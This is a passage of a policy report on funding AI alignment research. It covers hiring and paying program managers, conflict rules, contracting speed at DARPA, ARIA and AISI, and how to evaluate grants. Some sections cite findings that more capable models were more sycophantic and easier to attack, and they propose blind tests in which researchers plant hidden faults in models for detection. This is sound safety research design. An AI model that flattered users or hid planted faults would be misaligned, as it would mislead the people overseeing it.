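| Federal program manager on the general scale (2026) | $169,279–$197,200 |
| DARPA expert hired under its special authority | Up to 150% of the Vice President's pay |
| ARPA-H staff | Up to the president's salary ($400,000) |

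AISI's best-paid researchers earn £145,000, or about $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound, which is roughly what a federal employee at the top of the general scale earns. The private market seems to pay considerably more. The $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers would come to about $290,000 over 48 full-time weeks. Short contracts tend to pay more per hour than permanent jobs, but frontier developers also give their staff shares, which a government can't match.

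Higher pay is easiest to justify for program managers. An extra £150,000 a year for three years costs £450,000, or 0.9% of a £50 million program, so it is worthwhile if it attracts a manager who makes the program even 1% more valuable. ARIA pays its chief executive more than £380,000 a year, so a British agency of this kind can offer high salaries. The case is weaker for researchers, who direct less money and whose current employers can raise their offers. AISI competes better by offering access to unreleased models and freedom from product deadlines.

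Better pay also attracts more applicants, but as with proposals, selecting more accurately helps more than enlarging the pool. When an agency picks one manager from ten applicants with an accuracy of 0.2, the expected gain is 0.31σ. Doubling the number of applicants raises the gain to 0.37σ, while raising the accuracy to 0.3 with ten applicants raises it to 0.46σ.

### Hiring outside the ordinary rules

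DARPA can fill up to 140 posts without following civil service appointment rules, under the U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering*. Each person can stay for four years, plus up to two more if the director decides the agency needs them. In practice, program managers start with two years and can extend to four, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*. They must be US citizens and get a security clearance, which rules out many alignment researchers.

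Congress gives this authority only to named defense bodies, and CAISI isn't one of them. A Pentagon AI office had five such posts, but its authority expired at the end of 2024. If the US government wants program managers for alignment, it should therefore put them in DARPA or ask Congress to give CAISI the same authority.

ARPA-H shows how fast a new agency can hire with similar powers. Between April 2022 and July 2024 it hired 66 scientific staff, more than half its workforce, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. It hired most of them through an expedited process and gave ten a pay incentive.

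A federal agency can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets a university or an eligible non-profit lend someone for up to two years, renewable for two more. The person can stay on their employer's payroll, so this suits a professor who wouldn't resign a permanent post. Companies can't lend staff this way, but DARPA's *Management and Program Analyst Job in Arlington, VA* (2025) mentions a separate program for people from the private sector.

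Direct hire is a smaller exception. The agency still advertises the job but skips the usual ranking of applicants. This saves time but doesn't raise the salary. In 2021 Congress told the Pentagon to review its guidance on using direct hire for AI staff.

Britain is more open to hiring foreigners. AISI may hire people of any nationality, subject to security checks, and ARIA can sponsor visas for its directors and their families. This is an advantage because the field has only hundreds of full-time researchers.

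ARIA recruits its directors in cohorts so it can compare candidates and train them together, but the process is slow. Applications for the third cohort close on 28 September 2026, the finalists' day is 10 December, and directors start in May 2027, about seven months after the deadline (Fisher, *Become an ARIA Programme Director*). The previous cohort was due to start in April 2025, so someone who misses a deadline could wait two years. An alignment funder should keep a place open between cohorts, because the right person may be available only briefly.

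### Testing for taste

DARPA asks applicants to submit a program proposal that answers the Heilmeier Catechism, a set of questions about what the program would achieve, what is new about it, what it would cost and how to check progress. ARIA doesn't require a complete plan. In 2024 it gave candidates a technical task in an interview with an outside expert, then invited the finalists to spend a day with its directors, executives and some board members.

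An alignment funder could combine the two approaches:

1. Pay five finalists £15,000 each to write a ten-page thesis, including the forecasts it depends on and what would make them stop.
2. Have two skeptics from different schools of thought attack each thesis, first in writing and then in person, and give the candidate a week to revise it.
3. Ask for the last ten research choices the candidate made, including projects they turned down, and have former colleagues confirm the list.
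4. Give every candidate descriptions of 20 finished but unpublished experiments and ask them to predict the results.

The payments would cost £75,000, or 0.15% of a £50 million program.

In the second step, the judges should check whether the candidate fixes the weak parts of the thesis and keeps the strong ones. The written exchange comes first because a fluent speaker can defend a bad plan well in person.

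Past bets are the most direct evidence of a candidate's taste, but most candidates have made too few to judge by. Suppose one candidate in ten has excellent taste and picks successful projects 40% of the time, while the others do so 20% of the time. A candidate with at least four successes in ten bets then has a 36% chance of being excellent, up from 10% but still less than even. Judges will also often disagree about what counts as a success in alignment theory.

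The prediction test produces 20 more results in an afternoon, and AISI's grantees could supply the experiments. However, someone who predicts experimental results well can still choose experiments that don't matter.

Grant officers are easier to test. An agency can give candidates ten old proposals, including two it knows are other work relabelled as alignment research, and ask them to identify the two and explain their choices.

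There is little evidence that such tests work. Studies of ordinary hiring find that structured interviews and samples of real work predict job performance moderately well. But most employers can see within a year or two who is good at the job, while a program manager's choices may take a decade to judge. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether writing a thesis, or defending one against skeptics, identifies better program managers. Goldstein and Kearney's study of ARPA-E covers what directors did after the agency chose them.

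A funder should treat its first hires as an experiment. It can keep the scores of all finalists, including those it rejects, and compare them with the finalists' later work. It can also let a new manager spend the first £5 million of a £50 million budget before it approves the rest.

### When managers know the applicants

If a manager has worked with one in ten of the field's researchers and each applying team has three people, about 27% of applications will include a former colleague. If the manager had to step aside every time, the agency would lose their judgment on all of those applications.

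UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, accepts that people in the same field know each other. Its *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors reviewers and panellists* doesn't disqualify assessors for knowing an applicant, but they must still declare any interest.

ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) names partners, siblings, children and parents as connected people, along with anyone else whose relationship could affect a decision or reasonably appear to. Former colleagues fall under that last, vague category. Staff must disclose conflicts on their first day and whenever a new one seems likely, and ARIA then draws up a plan for managing each one. The person may have to step aside, or a colleague without a conflict may "validate" the decision by shadowing it. But the colleague checks only that the person followed due process, and a manager can do that and still favor a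 friend. Staff should have to step aside when a decision involves a relative, a company they hold shares in or a likely future employer. For former colleagues, validation and a published reason for the award should be enough.

American rules are stricter about money. It is a crime for federal employees to take part in a decision that affects their own finances or those of a company they are negotiating a job with. The rule also covers people on loan to the government, so a visiting professor generally can't help decide on an application from their own university. Former officials can take a job at a company they funded, but they can never represent anyone before the government on a specific grant or contract they handled.

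Fixed terms make that last problem worse. In their final year, managers will be thinking about their next job, and the best-paid jobs in alignment are at the companies whose safety claims the research might contradict. A government could offer managers six months' pay after they leave if they agree not to join an AI developer during that time. At £150,000 a year, this would cost £75,000 per manager. ARIA now lets exceptional candidates propose working 80% of full time, but an alignment director should not spend the fifth day working for a developer.

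Outsiders can check little of this at ARIA. ARIA updates its public register of interests every quarter but leaves out personal shareholdings, recently expired interests and the interests of connected people. For an alignment program, it could therefore omit a director's shares in an AI developer and the job they just left. ARIA is also exempt from freedom of information requests. In July 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had no plans to change this, because ARIA is a small body that should spend most of its effort on its research missions (Hansard, 2025). Publishing directors' recent employers and their shares in AI companies would take very little effort.

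### When people leave

ARIA's staff turnover rose from 7.5% to 17.3% in 2025–26. The figure includes people whose fixed terms or secondments ended. The share of staff on fixed terms rose from 25% in March 2025 to 37% in March 2026. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, told a House of Commons committee that the agency is designed to replace its programme directors and chief executive regularly, so that it always feels somewhat like a start-up.

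Short terms are a bigger drawback when the job takes longer to learn. If a new manager needs six months to become fully effective, learning the job takes up a quarter of a two-year term but only a tenth of a five-year one. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, appoints its managers for three to five years. That seems better for alignment than DARPA's initial two-year term, provided the agency can end an appointment early.

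ARIA added the loss of key people to its list of main risks in 2025–26. It has responded with written guides to the roles and procedures of critical teams and agreements for temporary cover. These will keep payments and reviews going, but a new manager won't learn from them why an attractive idea failed three years ago.

Managers could preserve more of that knowledge by writing a paragraph on each serious proposal, explaining why they funded or rejected it and forecasting what the work would find. The next manager would learn which ideas people had already considered. The agency would also have a dated record of each manager's decisions and forecasts, giving recruiters the evidence of taste they now lack.

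A new manager should also overlap with the old one. Three months of overlap at £150,000 a year costs £37,500. ARIA managed without a formal overlap on Safeguarded AI because Ammann already worked there, but colleagues may leave too, as when Irving and several others left AISI's alignment team for the same new organization. With fixed terms, an agency knows when most of its managers will leave. If recruitment takes seven months, as at ARIA, applications should close at least ten months before a manager's last day to allow for the overlap.

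## Contracting fast enough to matter

Good managers and reviewers can't help much if the research they choose is out of date when the money arrives. AI Forge published its second list of problems before announcing any awards from the first. Britain's Alignment Project closed applications in September 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. A team that had proposed experiments on the newest models probably had to revise its plan before AISI announced the grants in February.

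Delay hurts some projects more than others. Suppose a project loses half its value every h months, because models change or somebody else does the work. After a delay of t months:

remaining value = original value × 2^(−t ÷ h)

As a guess, h might be 18 months for an experiment on current models and ten years for a theorem about oversight. After a delay of 163 days, the time between the Alignment Project's deadline and its announcement, the experiment would lose 19% of its value and the theorem 3%. Three extra months of review would be worthwhile only if they made the chosen projects more valuable, by about 12% for experiments and 2% for theory. A funder should therefore decide quickly on experiments, but can spend longer reviewing theory proposals.

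### From deadline to award

Some of the dates below are planned dates. The X-Labs dates come from NSF's *Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging*. The dates for a pitch day at DARPA's Defense Sciences Office come from Sweetspot's *DSO Pitch Day Solicitation* (2025), a summary of official files. The AI Forge deadline comes from a grants database's listing of DARPA's call. For ordinary grants, NSF aims to give applicants a decision within six months, and the paperwork then takes about another month. Fast Grants was a private fund for Covid-19 research.

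| Program | Call | Deadline | Award | Deadline to award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | 30 July 2025 | 10 September 2025 | Announced 20 February 2026 | 163 days |
| AI Forge, first cycle | Summer 2026 | 24 August 2026 | None announced by 25 November 2026 | Over 93 days |
| NSF X-Labs, sensing and imaging | May 2026 | 13 July 2026 | Planned for November 2026, none listed by 3 December | Over 143 days |
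| Typical NSF grant | Varies | Varies | Varies | About 7 months |
| DARPA pitch day | 7 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 | Planned for 19 January or 13 February 2026 | 84 or 109 days |
| ARIA cybersecurity call | May 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Start planned for 1 September 2026 | 62 days |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | None | None | 2026 | 6 weeks from first conversation |
| Fast Grants | April 2020 | Rolling | 2020 | 2 days for the first decisions |

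Planned dates tend to be too early. UK AISI had meant to notify applicants 56 to 70 days after the deadline. Some teams may have heard back before the public announcement, but the published dates don't show when.

A shortage of money is more likely than legal paperwork to have been the main cause of the delay. The fund was still millions of pounds short after the planned decision date. The paperwork was designed to be quick, since AISI used a standard, non-negotiable agreement, gave winners a week to sign it, and planned to start projects within two weeks of signing. A funder can sign its first grants while still raising more money from partners, and add projects from the ranked list later.

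Large programs can also be quick. The US Department of Energy announced its Genesis Mission call in March 2026 and had made 278 awards by 22 July, according to UW–Madison (2026), even though the call drew the largest response in the department's history.

### What an other transaction changes

An other transaction (OT) is a US federal agreement that is neither a standard procurement contract nor a grant. DARPA has had the authority to sign OTs since 1989, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026). NSF relies on a separate law, 42 U.S.C. § 19116, for X-Labs.

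The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchases, doesn't apply to OTs, so officials and the research team can write their own terms on things like costs, inventions and how to end the agreement. This helps small groups that have never worked for the government. Under one DARPA scheme, for example, a team needs a government-reviewed accounting system to get a procurement contract but not to sign an OT.

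Many other rules still apply. For X-Labs, NSF holds a competition, checks for conflicts of interest and enforces the research-security laws. The lead organization must register in a federal database, which can take ten days. DARPA's model agreement for the pitch day has clauses on civil rights, cyber incidents and foreign access to technology.

Negotiating the terms of an OT can use up the time the OT was supposed to save. DARPA's *Other Transaction for Research*, another model agreement, lets teams suggest changes if they explain each one, but reviewing those changes takes time. DARPA's *Accelerated Award Option Election and Attestation Form* offers a faster route for projects of up to $2 million. If a team accepts the model terms in advance and documents all its costs, DARPA promises to make the award within 30 days of telling the team it has won. Most alignment grants would fit under that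 limit, since the Alignment Project's usual maximum of £1 million is about $1.3 million. The best way to use an OT is probably to offer every team the same short, sensible agreement without negotiation.

### What auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has audited the Pentagon's OTs several times. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that officials like being able to customize OTs, but that OTs can involve less oversight of contractors' costs than standard contracts. It also reports that the Pentagon doesn't track critical information that would help show whether OTs work as intended. For example, the Pentagon records when a prototype OT leads to a production OT, but GAO has called for it to also track when one leads to a standard contract, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report Finds DOD Lacks Data to Assess Effectiveness*.

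Earlier audits found similar gaps. HSToday's *Defense Department's Use of OTAs Has Spiked Significantly, GAO Finds* reported that two of 11 OTs examined were awarded without prior review by the proper officials. In *Audit finds lack of 'systemic approach' for tracking tens of billions*, Sherman (2022) reported that the Pentagon awarded more than $24 billion through OTs between 2019 and 2021 without systematically tracking which consortia received the awards.

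The most encouraging figure in these audits is weak evidence that OTs attract companies new to defense work. Such companies played a significant part in 88% of the OTs in one period, but the law makes their participation one of the main conditions for using a prototype OT. The audits cover military prototypes, which cost far more than a typical alignment grant. They are a good reason to keep better records, but they don't establish whether OTs are faster.

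### ARIA's exemptions

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 gave Britain's ARIA similar freedom. It exempts ARIA from the usual public procurement rules and leaves it outside freedom of information law. It also lets ARIA give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but has a high risk of failure. This makes a quick decision easier to defend if the project fails.

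Procurement rules cover purchases, not grants, so AISI could run the Alignment Project without ARIA's exemption from them. The exemption helps ARIA more when it buys a service, such as computing, because it can choose a supplier without a formal tender. A government that wants faster alignment grants should therefore look first at its own approvals, which it can shorten without a new law.

### Using a non-profit to sign the contracts

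A government can also sign one agreement with a non-profit and have it sign the contracts with researchers, as DARPA does with Riverside Research for AI Forge. The non-profit can add staff when many contracts arrive at once, but it must pass on many of the government's conditions. In June 2026 DARPA asked universities which of these conditions, such as limits on publishing, usually prevent them from signing within 30 days. Every funder should ask this before writing its terms.

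Using an administrator also adds handovers. GovSignals lists 11 steps in AI Forge, and at three of them Riverside sends universities a letter passing on news or decisions. Riverside could save time by agreeing terms with every team that reaches Pitch Day before the council picks the winners. If 20 teams pitch, eight win and each negotiation costs $3,000, negotiating with the 12 losing teams would cost $36,000. That would be worth spending to start up to $12 million of research a month earlier.

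### Paying for milestones

With milestone payments, a funder can sign quickly because it risks only part of the money at a time. But the team may have to work before it gets paid. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears after a progress report. A team that spends a £450,000 grant evenly over 12 months spends £37,500 a month. If AISI takes a month to check the report and pay, the team needs £75,000 of its own money to cover its first two months. A university can manage this, but a new non-profit may not be able to. AISI allows one advance payment in exceptional cases, and should offer it routinely to small groups.

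The DARPA pitch day had a better arrangement. Teams could get up to $400,000 in four fixed payments, the first due in month one for presenting a technical plan.

In the main phase of X-Labs, NSF pays a regular amount for quarterly reports and a larger amount for measurable technical progress. Teams can ask to renegotiate their targets when the technology changes, and NSF expects even good teams to miss some of the risky ones. Measurable targets suit a project to build a secure sandbox, but they could push a theorist to choose easy theorems. A funder could instead pay the theorist for a clear account of which assumptions failed, even if the work produced no proof.

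### Small grants on short forms

Fast Grants is the best-known case of very quick funding. Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu started it in April 2020 with an application form that took less than 30 minutes to complete, and gave out over $50 million. In a survey they reported in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64% of the recipients who responded said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months.

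Recipients have a reason to praise their funder, and the survey did not compare them with rejected applicants. Covid-19 research also had many experienced scientists with laboratories who could change topic quickly. Alignment has fewer such people, so reviewers would learn less from a short form about whether an unknown applicant can do the work.

Staff may not make quick grants just because they are allowed to. From 1990 to 2006, an NSF scheme let staff make small exploratory grants without outside review. Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander's 2013 evaluation found that the scheme had supported some transformative research. But staff spent only about 0.6% of NSF's budget on it, although the rules allowed 5%. An alignment funder that wants its officers to make quick grants should set a minimum they must spend as well as a maximum. For example, two officers could award up to £50,000 within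 ten days on the basis of a two-page form, and be required to spend at least £1 million a year this way. Someone else could review a sample of the grants afterwards.

### Buying computing power and model access

A team can win a grant quickly and then wait months for processors or permission to use a model. AI Forge and the Alignment Project both supply computing power centrally. A funder can instead give teams money to buy their own, which is usually quickest when they need only a small amount.

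Buying computing centrally saves money only if the contract is ready in time. If 60 teams each need £50,000 of computing, a joint purchase at a 20% discount saves £600,000. But if just six teams with the £450,000 grants above sit idle for three months waiting for the computing, the lost time costs £675,000. The funder should sign the computing contract before it opens the call for proposals.

Agencies can also save time by using existing government contracts. In August 2025, the US government's central purchasing agency made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to k4i's *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide*. But k4i also describes how FEMA, the disaster agency, used an existing contract to meet a deadline and couldn't add the terms it wanted, including testing after the award. Alignment researchers would probably have the same trouble, because a contract written for office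 work is unlikely to let them retrain a model or study its internal activity.

Companies also retire models, sometimes in the middle of a project. If a team has spent six months measuring how one version reacts to tests, it can't simply continue with the next. The access agreement should therefore include:

- a fixed version of the model, available until a year after the project ends so that others can repeat the work;
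- permission to provoke harmful behavior, so that the company's automatic systems don't close the researchers' accounts;
- an open model to switch to if access ends, with money set aside to repeat the main experiments on it.

A company may not want to keep an old model running for a year, but it could agree to run it for one week every three months. The researchers should also repeat the same set of prompts every month. GAO reports concerns that AI systems that agencies buy may perform worse over time, and a team that doesn't check for this could mistake a decline for an effect of its experiment.

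### How fast contracting goes wrong

Competition can become too weak even when everyone follows the rules. Only teams that win an NSF planning award, based on an eight-page proposal and a presentation, can compete for the larger X-Labs awards of up to $50 million a year. DARPA's pitch day gave teams 20 days to apply, and a newcomer could spend half of that time registering. Fewer proposals per award or repeated wins by the same organizations would be warning signs. Publishing the topic a month before the call opens would help newcomers without causing delays.

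Without good records, a funder may be unable to explain why a program was slow. It can avoid this by recording five dates for each grant: when the call opened and closed, and when the funder decided, signed and first paid. Publishing these dates would also let applicants plan.

Disputes over ownership often start only when a result becomes valuable. At DARPA's pitch day, teams kept their intellectual property but gave the government the right to use their data for its own purposes. DARPA broadened that right nine days after it published the call. Alignment research needs more than government use rights, because AI developers must also be able to adopt the results. AI Forge handles this better by asking for permissive open-source licenses and making applicants declare any earlier work they plan to build on. A funder can spot licensing problems early by checking whether one grantee can legally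 use another's code.

Security rules can exclude researchers without making the work safer. For X-Labs, citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can't be senior staff, even if they have worked in California for ten years. In AI Forge, even permanent residents have to file the forms for foreign participants. Yet DARPA's pitch day, which also funded only fundamental research, was open to foreign researchers who complied with the regulations. A funder can measure the effect of such rules by counting the people who drop out of teams between the first proposal and the signed agreement. If many do, it should keep the strict checks for projects that use confidential models or data, and let foreign researchers start on the rest.

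## Judging whether the money worked and when to stop

An official has to decide which projects deserve more money and which should end. Citations usually come too late to help. If a team starts in January 2027 and publishes its first paper in mid-2028, a funder deciding on renewal at the end of 2028 has six months of citations to judge by. In a small field, citations also partly measure how many people belong to the author's school of thought.

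A new model can score higher on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable, in which case the grant may have had nothing to do with the improvement. Benchmark scores are still tempting to use because they are available within days.

### When a safety score measures capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, ran the first broad test of how often this happens. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. That sum, the capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings matched:

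| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used in research on scalable oversight | 89% |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safety training | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

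Higher scores mean safer behavior on all of these benchmarks, so the more capable models, which scored lower on sycophancy, were more sycophantic. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability about as well as a capability benchmark does. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants.

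They also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, but their data don't fully support this. A high score on QuALITY isn't evidence of better oversight, but oversight researchers can use its questions to measure how much a method helps a weak judge, which capability alone doesn't determine. The study also leaves out research on transparency and hidden triggers because those areas had no well-established benchmarks.

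Later work supports the warning but complicates it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. In one common bias test, a model is told only that Maria and John go to the gym, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model can fail through prejudice or poor reasoning. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked different models best, though Desai and colleagues point out that a concept like safety may have several parts.

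The choice of metric matters too. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark that asks models to spot unsafe behavior in records of what AI agents did. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the benchmark's main metric, which is higher than five of the 21 real models scored. When the models' accuracy on unsafe records and on safe records was averaged, the result had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but the correlation for safe records alone was only 0.16. A small sample also misled Wang and colleagues. Two safety scores seemed to trade off against each other across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the pattern vanished with 18 models (+0.02).

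Safety does not simply rise with capability, though. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), safety training reduced agents' vulnerability more than general capability gains would predict.

A funder can avoid much of the problem by having grantees test the same model with and without their method. Ren and colleagues found that researchers tend to drop this practice as a benchmark becomes popular, so it belongs in the grant agreement. If a team has trained a new model, the funder can subtract the gain that capability would predict:

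gain from the method ≈ change in safety score − b × change in capability score

Here b is how much the safety score typically rises, across models, for each extra point of capability. Suppose honesty rises by 12 points, capability rises by 2, and b is 5. Capability then accounts for 10 of the 12 points, which leaves 2 for the method. This correction is rough because b is estimated from a few dozen models at most.

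### Signs that are harder to fake

Replication is probably the best general check on experiments. A funder could set aside 5% of a £450,000 grant, or £22,500, to pay another group to repeat the main experiment on a different model. The second group should work from the published paper and code, without help from the original group, and get the same fee whatever it finds.

Use by a frontier developer is good evidence that a method works outside the laboratory. The official should ask which models the developer used it on and what changed as a result, because a developer asked only "do you use this?" might say yes just to be polite. A developer that won't answer publicly may tell AISI in confidence. Developers will more readily adopt methods that also improve their products, so adoption alone doesn't prove that a method makes models safer.

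The funder can test methods that detect misbehavior by planting faults in models and running a blind test. The test can be scored like the proposed $2 million prize, with points deducted for false alarms. The researchers shouldn't know how many of the models are faulty.

Theoretical research can succeed by making a problem more precise. To measure this, the funder could describe ten imaginary results at the start of the grant and ask five outside researchers whether each one would solve the problem. It would repeat the exercise at the end, using the team's new statement of the problem. If the outsiders agreed on four of the ten results the first time and eight the second, the team has probably clarified the question. They could still all agree on the wrong question, so at least two of them should come from a rival school of thought.

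The easiest measure to collect is whether people stay in the field. The funder can record where each grantee works one and three years after the grant ends, and count separately those who came from other fields. But people can stay for years on work that produces nothing useful, so this shows only whether the field is growing.

### What would have happened without the grant

Good results don't prove that a grant was worthwhile, because the team might have achieved them anyway. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, dealt with this problem for the US Department of Energy's grants to small firms. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a line. As in the later study of Air Force competitions, the effect of the money shows up as a jump in results at the line. In simplified form:

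outcome = a + τ × funded + b × rank + error

"Funded" is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. The b term allows for better-ranked firms doing better even without a grant, and τ is the jump at the cutoff between winners and losers. Howell had rankings from 1995 to 2013, according to a report for the Department of Energy (2019), and measured each firm's rank relative to the cutoff in its own competition. In the appendix, Howell also checks whether firms on either side of the cutoff already differed before the grants.

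A first-phase grant, worth $150,000 in the later years, roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), estimated that the chance rose from 10% to 19%. The grants also increased patents and revenue, and helped firms that were short of money most. The prestige of winning probably doesn't explain the effect.

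Howell found that the larger second-phase grants had almost no measurable effect, apart from a small one on patents. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40% of first-phase winners didn't apply for a second-phase grant, and that those who did seem to have been weaker than those who didn't. An alignment funder that follows small trials with large awards should therefore evaluate the two stages separately and ask why some winners of the first don't apply for the second.

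Few alignment funds are large enough to copy this test. A fund needs about 240 projects on each side of the funding line to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 19%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A larger effect takes fewer projects to detect. If other groups use the results of 20% of unfunded teams and 40% of funded ones, about 80 projects a side would be enough, provided rank makes no difference near the line. If rank does make a difference there, the funder also has to estimate b, which can quadruple the number to about 310.

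The Alignment Project's first round rejected 41 shortlisted teams. Comparing them with the 41 lowest-ranked winners would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in success rate from 20% to 48%. A lottery among 41 middling proposals each round could detect a rise from 20% to 40% after about four rounds, because chance, not rank, would decide who wins.

Private money makes any such comparison harder. If a third of the rejected teams get an equivalent grant elsewhere, the rejected group's success rate rises from 20% to about 27%, and the comparison needs about 190 projects in each group instead of 80. The method also measures the effect of funding only on borderline projects, so it could miss most of a fund's value if that value comes from a few exceptional projects.

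A smaller fund can still call every team that narrowly missed out on funding and ask, 18 months later, what happened to its idea. If 30 of 41 such teams did the work anyway, the fund is probably paying for a lot of research that others would have supported.

### How often ARPA-E ended or changed projects

ARPA-E, the American energy agency whose directors can overrule reviewers, has published unusually detailed figures on what happens after an award. Its directors rate every project each quarter. Green means on track, yellow means behind but able to recover, and red means that the project has missed a major milestone and may not recover. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) shows how ratings changed from one quarter to the next:

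| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

The agency rarely ended a project. By early 2014 it had terminated 18 of 362, or 5%, its acting director said, according to Physics Today. Many of the rest were still running, so the final share was probably higher. Changes were much more common, and at least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed.

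Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold ’em* that staff changed timelines especially often and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff shortened or cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size. Staff probably chose weaker projects to cut, though the cuts may also have done some damage.

ARPA-E has no automatic rule for stopping projects, perhaps because such a rule would end some that could recover. Its ratings suggest that if it had stopped every project after two red quarters in a row, roughly a third of those projects might have improved in the next quarter. But a director can turn a red project yellow by giving it an easier milestone, so some of these improvements may not reflect real progress.

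Seventy percent of projects got a new director partway through, and the National Academies found no link between such a change and early termination. This is a weak test of whether directors protect projects they chose themselves, because so few projects were terminated early.

### Writing the end into the beginning

An alignment funder should expect to stop more than 5% of its projects, since it is paying for ideas that nobody can rank well in advance. A workable procedure is:

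1. Before signing, the manager writes down which results would end the project and how likely they are.
2. The agreement sets review dates for when evidence will exist, such as the month after a blind test.
3. Someone outside the program checks whether the project has met its conditions.
4. The manager continues, changes or ends the project. To keep one that failed its conditions, the manager has to explain why in writing, and can do this only once per project.
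5. A team that has to stop gets three more months of money to publish what it learned and find other work.
6. The money saved stays in the manager's program.

At each review, the manager should compare the project's expected value with its remaining cost and ignore what the funder has already spent. A useful test is whether the project would win a grant today as a new proposal at that price.

Managers will avoid ending projects if their superiors treat every ending as a mistake. (ARIA's first Safeguarded AI director hadn't realized that he could cancel his £18 million search.) The agency should instead judge managers on the accuracy of their forecasts. If a manager gives each of ten independent projects a 30% chance of being stopped, and those forecasts are right, there is only about a 3% chance that none will be stopped. A manager who stops none was probably too pessimistic at the start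 or too lenient later.

### A three-year interpretability program

Suppose a government spends £9 million on methods that find hidden faults by examining a model's internal activity. Four teams each get £600,000 a year for three years, which comes to £7.2 million. The other £1.8 million pays for test models, computing and replication.

The program starts only if three conditions hold. The teams must have full access to the models' internal workings. A separate group must be able to plant faults that a skilled tester can't find through prompts alone, since otherwise nobody needs the new methods. Each team must also have found at least one planted fault in a small model.

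At month 18, each team examines 20 new models, ten of them faulty, and has to classify every one. The decision depends on the number it gets right:

| Correct out of 20 | Chance if the method is right 80% of the time | Chance if the team is guessing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 80% | 2% | Continue to month 36 |
| 13 or 14 | 16% | 11% | Take a second test in four months |
| 12 or fewer | 3% | 87% | Stop |

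These figures assume that a team's errors are independent, so several groups should plant the faults in different ways. If each method has a 25% chance before the test of working this well, and otherwise does no better than guessing, a score of 15 or more raises that chance to 93%. There is a 38% chance that none of the four teams scores 15 or more on the first test. The minister should know this before the program begins, so that an early end isn't seen as a scandal.

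Stopping two teams at month 18 would save £1.8 million, or £1.5 million after three months of closing costs. The manager could spend the savings on repeating the best team's work or on a new approach.

The whole program should end at month 24 if no team has reached 15 on either test. It should also end early if ordinary AI agents with public tools do as well as the teams on the same models, because the government could then get the same results more cheaply. For teams that continue, the last test at month 36 should use a real fault, as in the proposed prize, and engineers from outside the program should run the method. If they can't find the fault, the government should publish the result and not pay for a second program.
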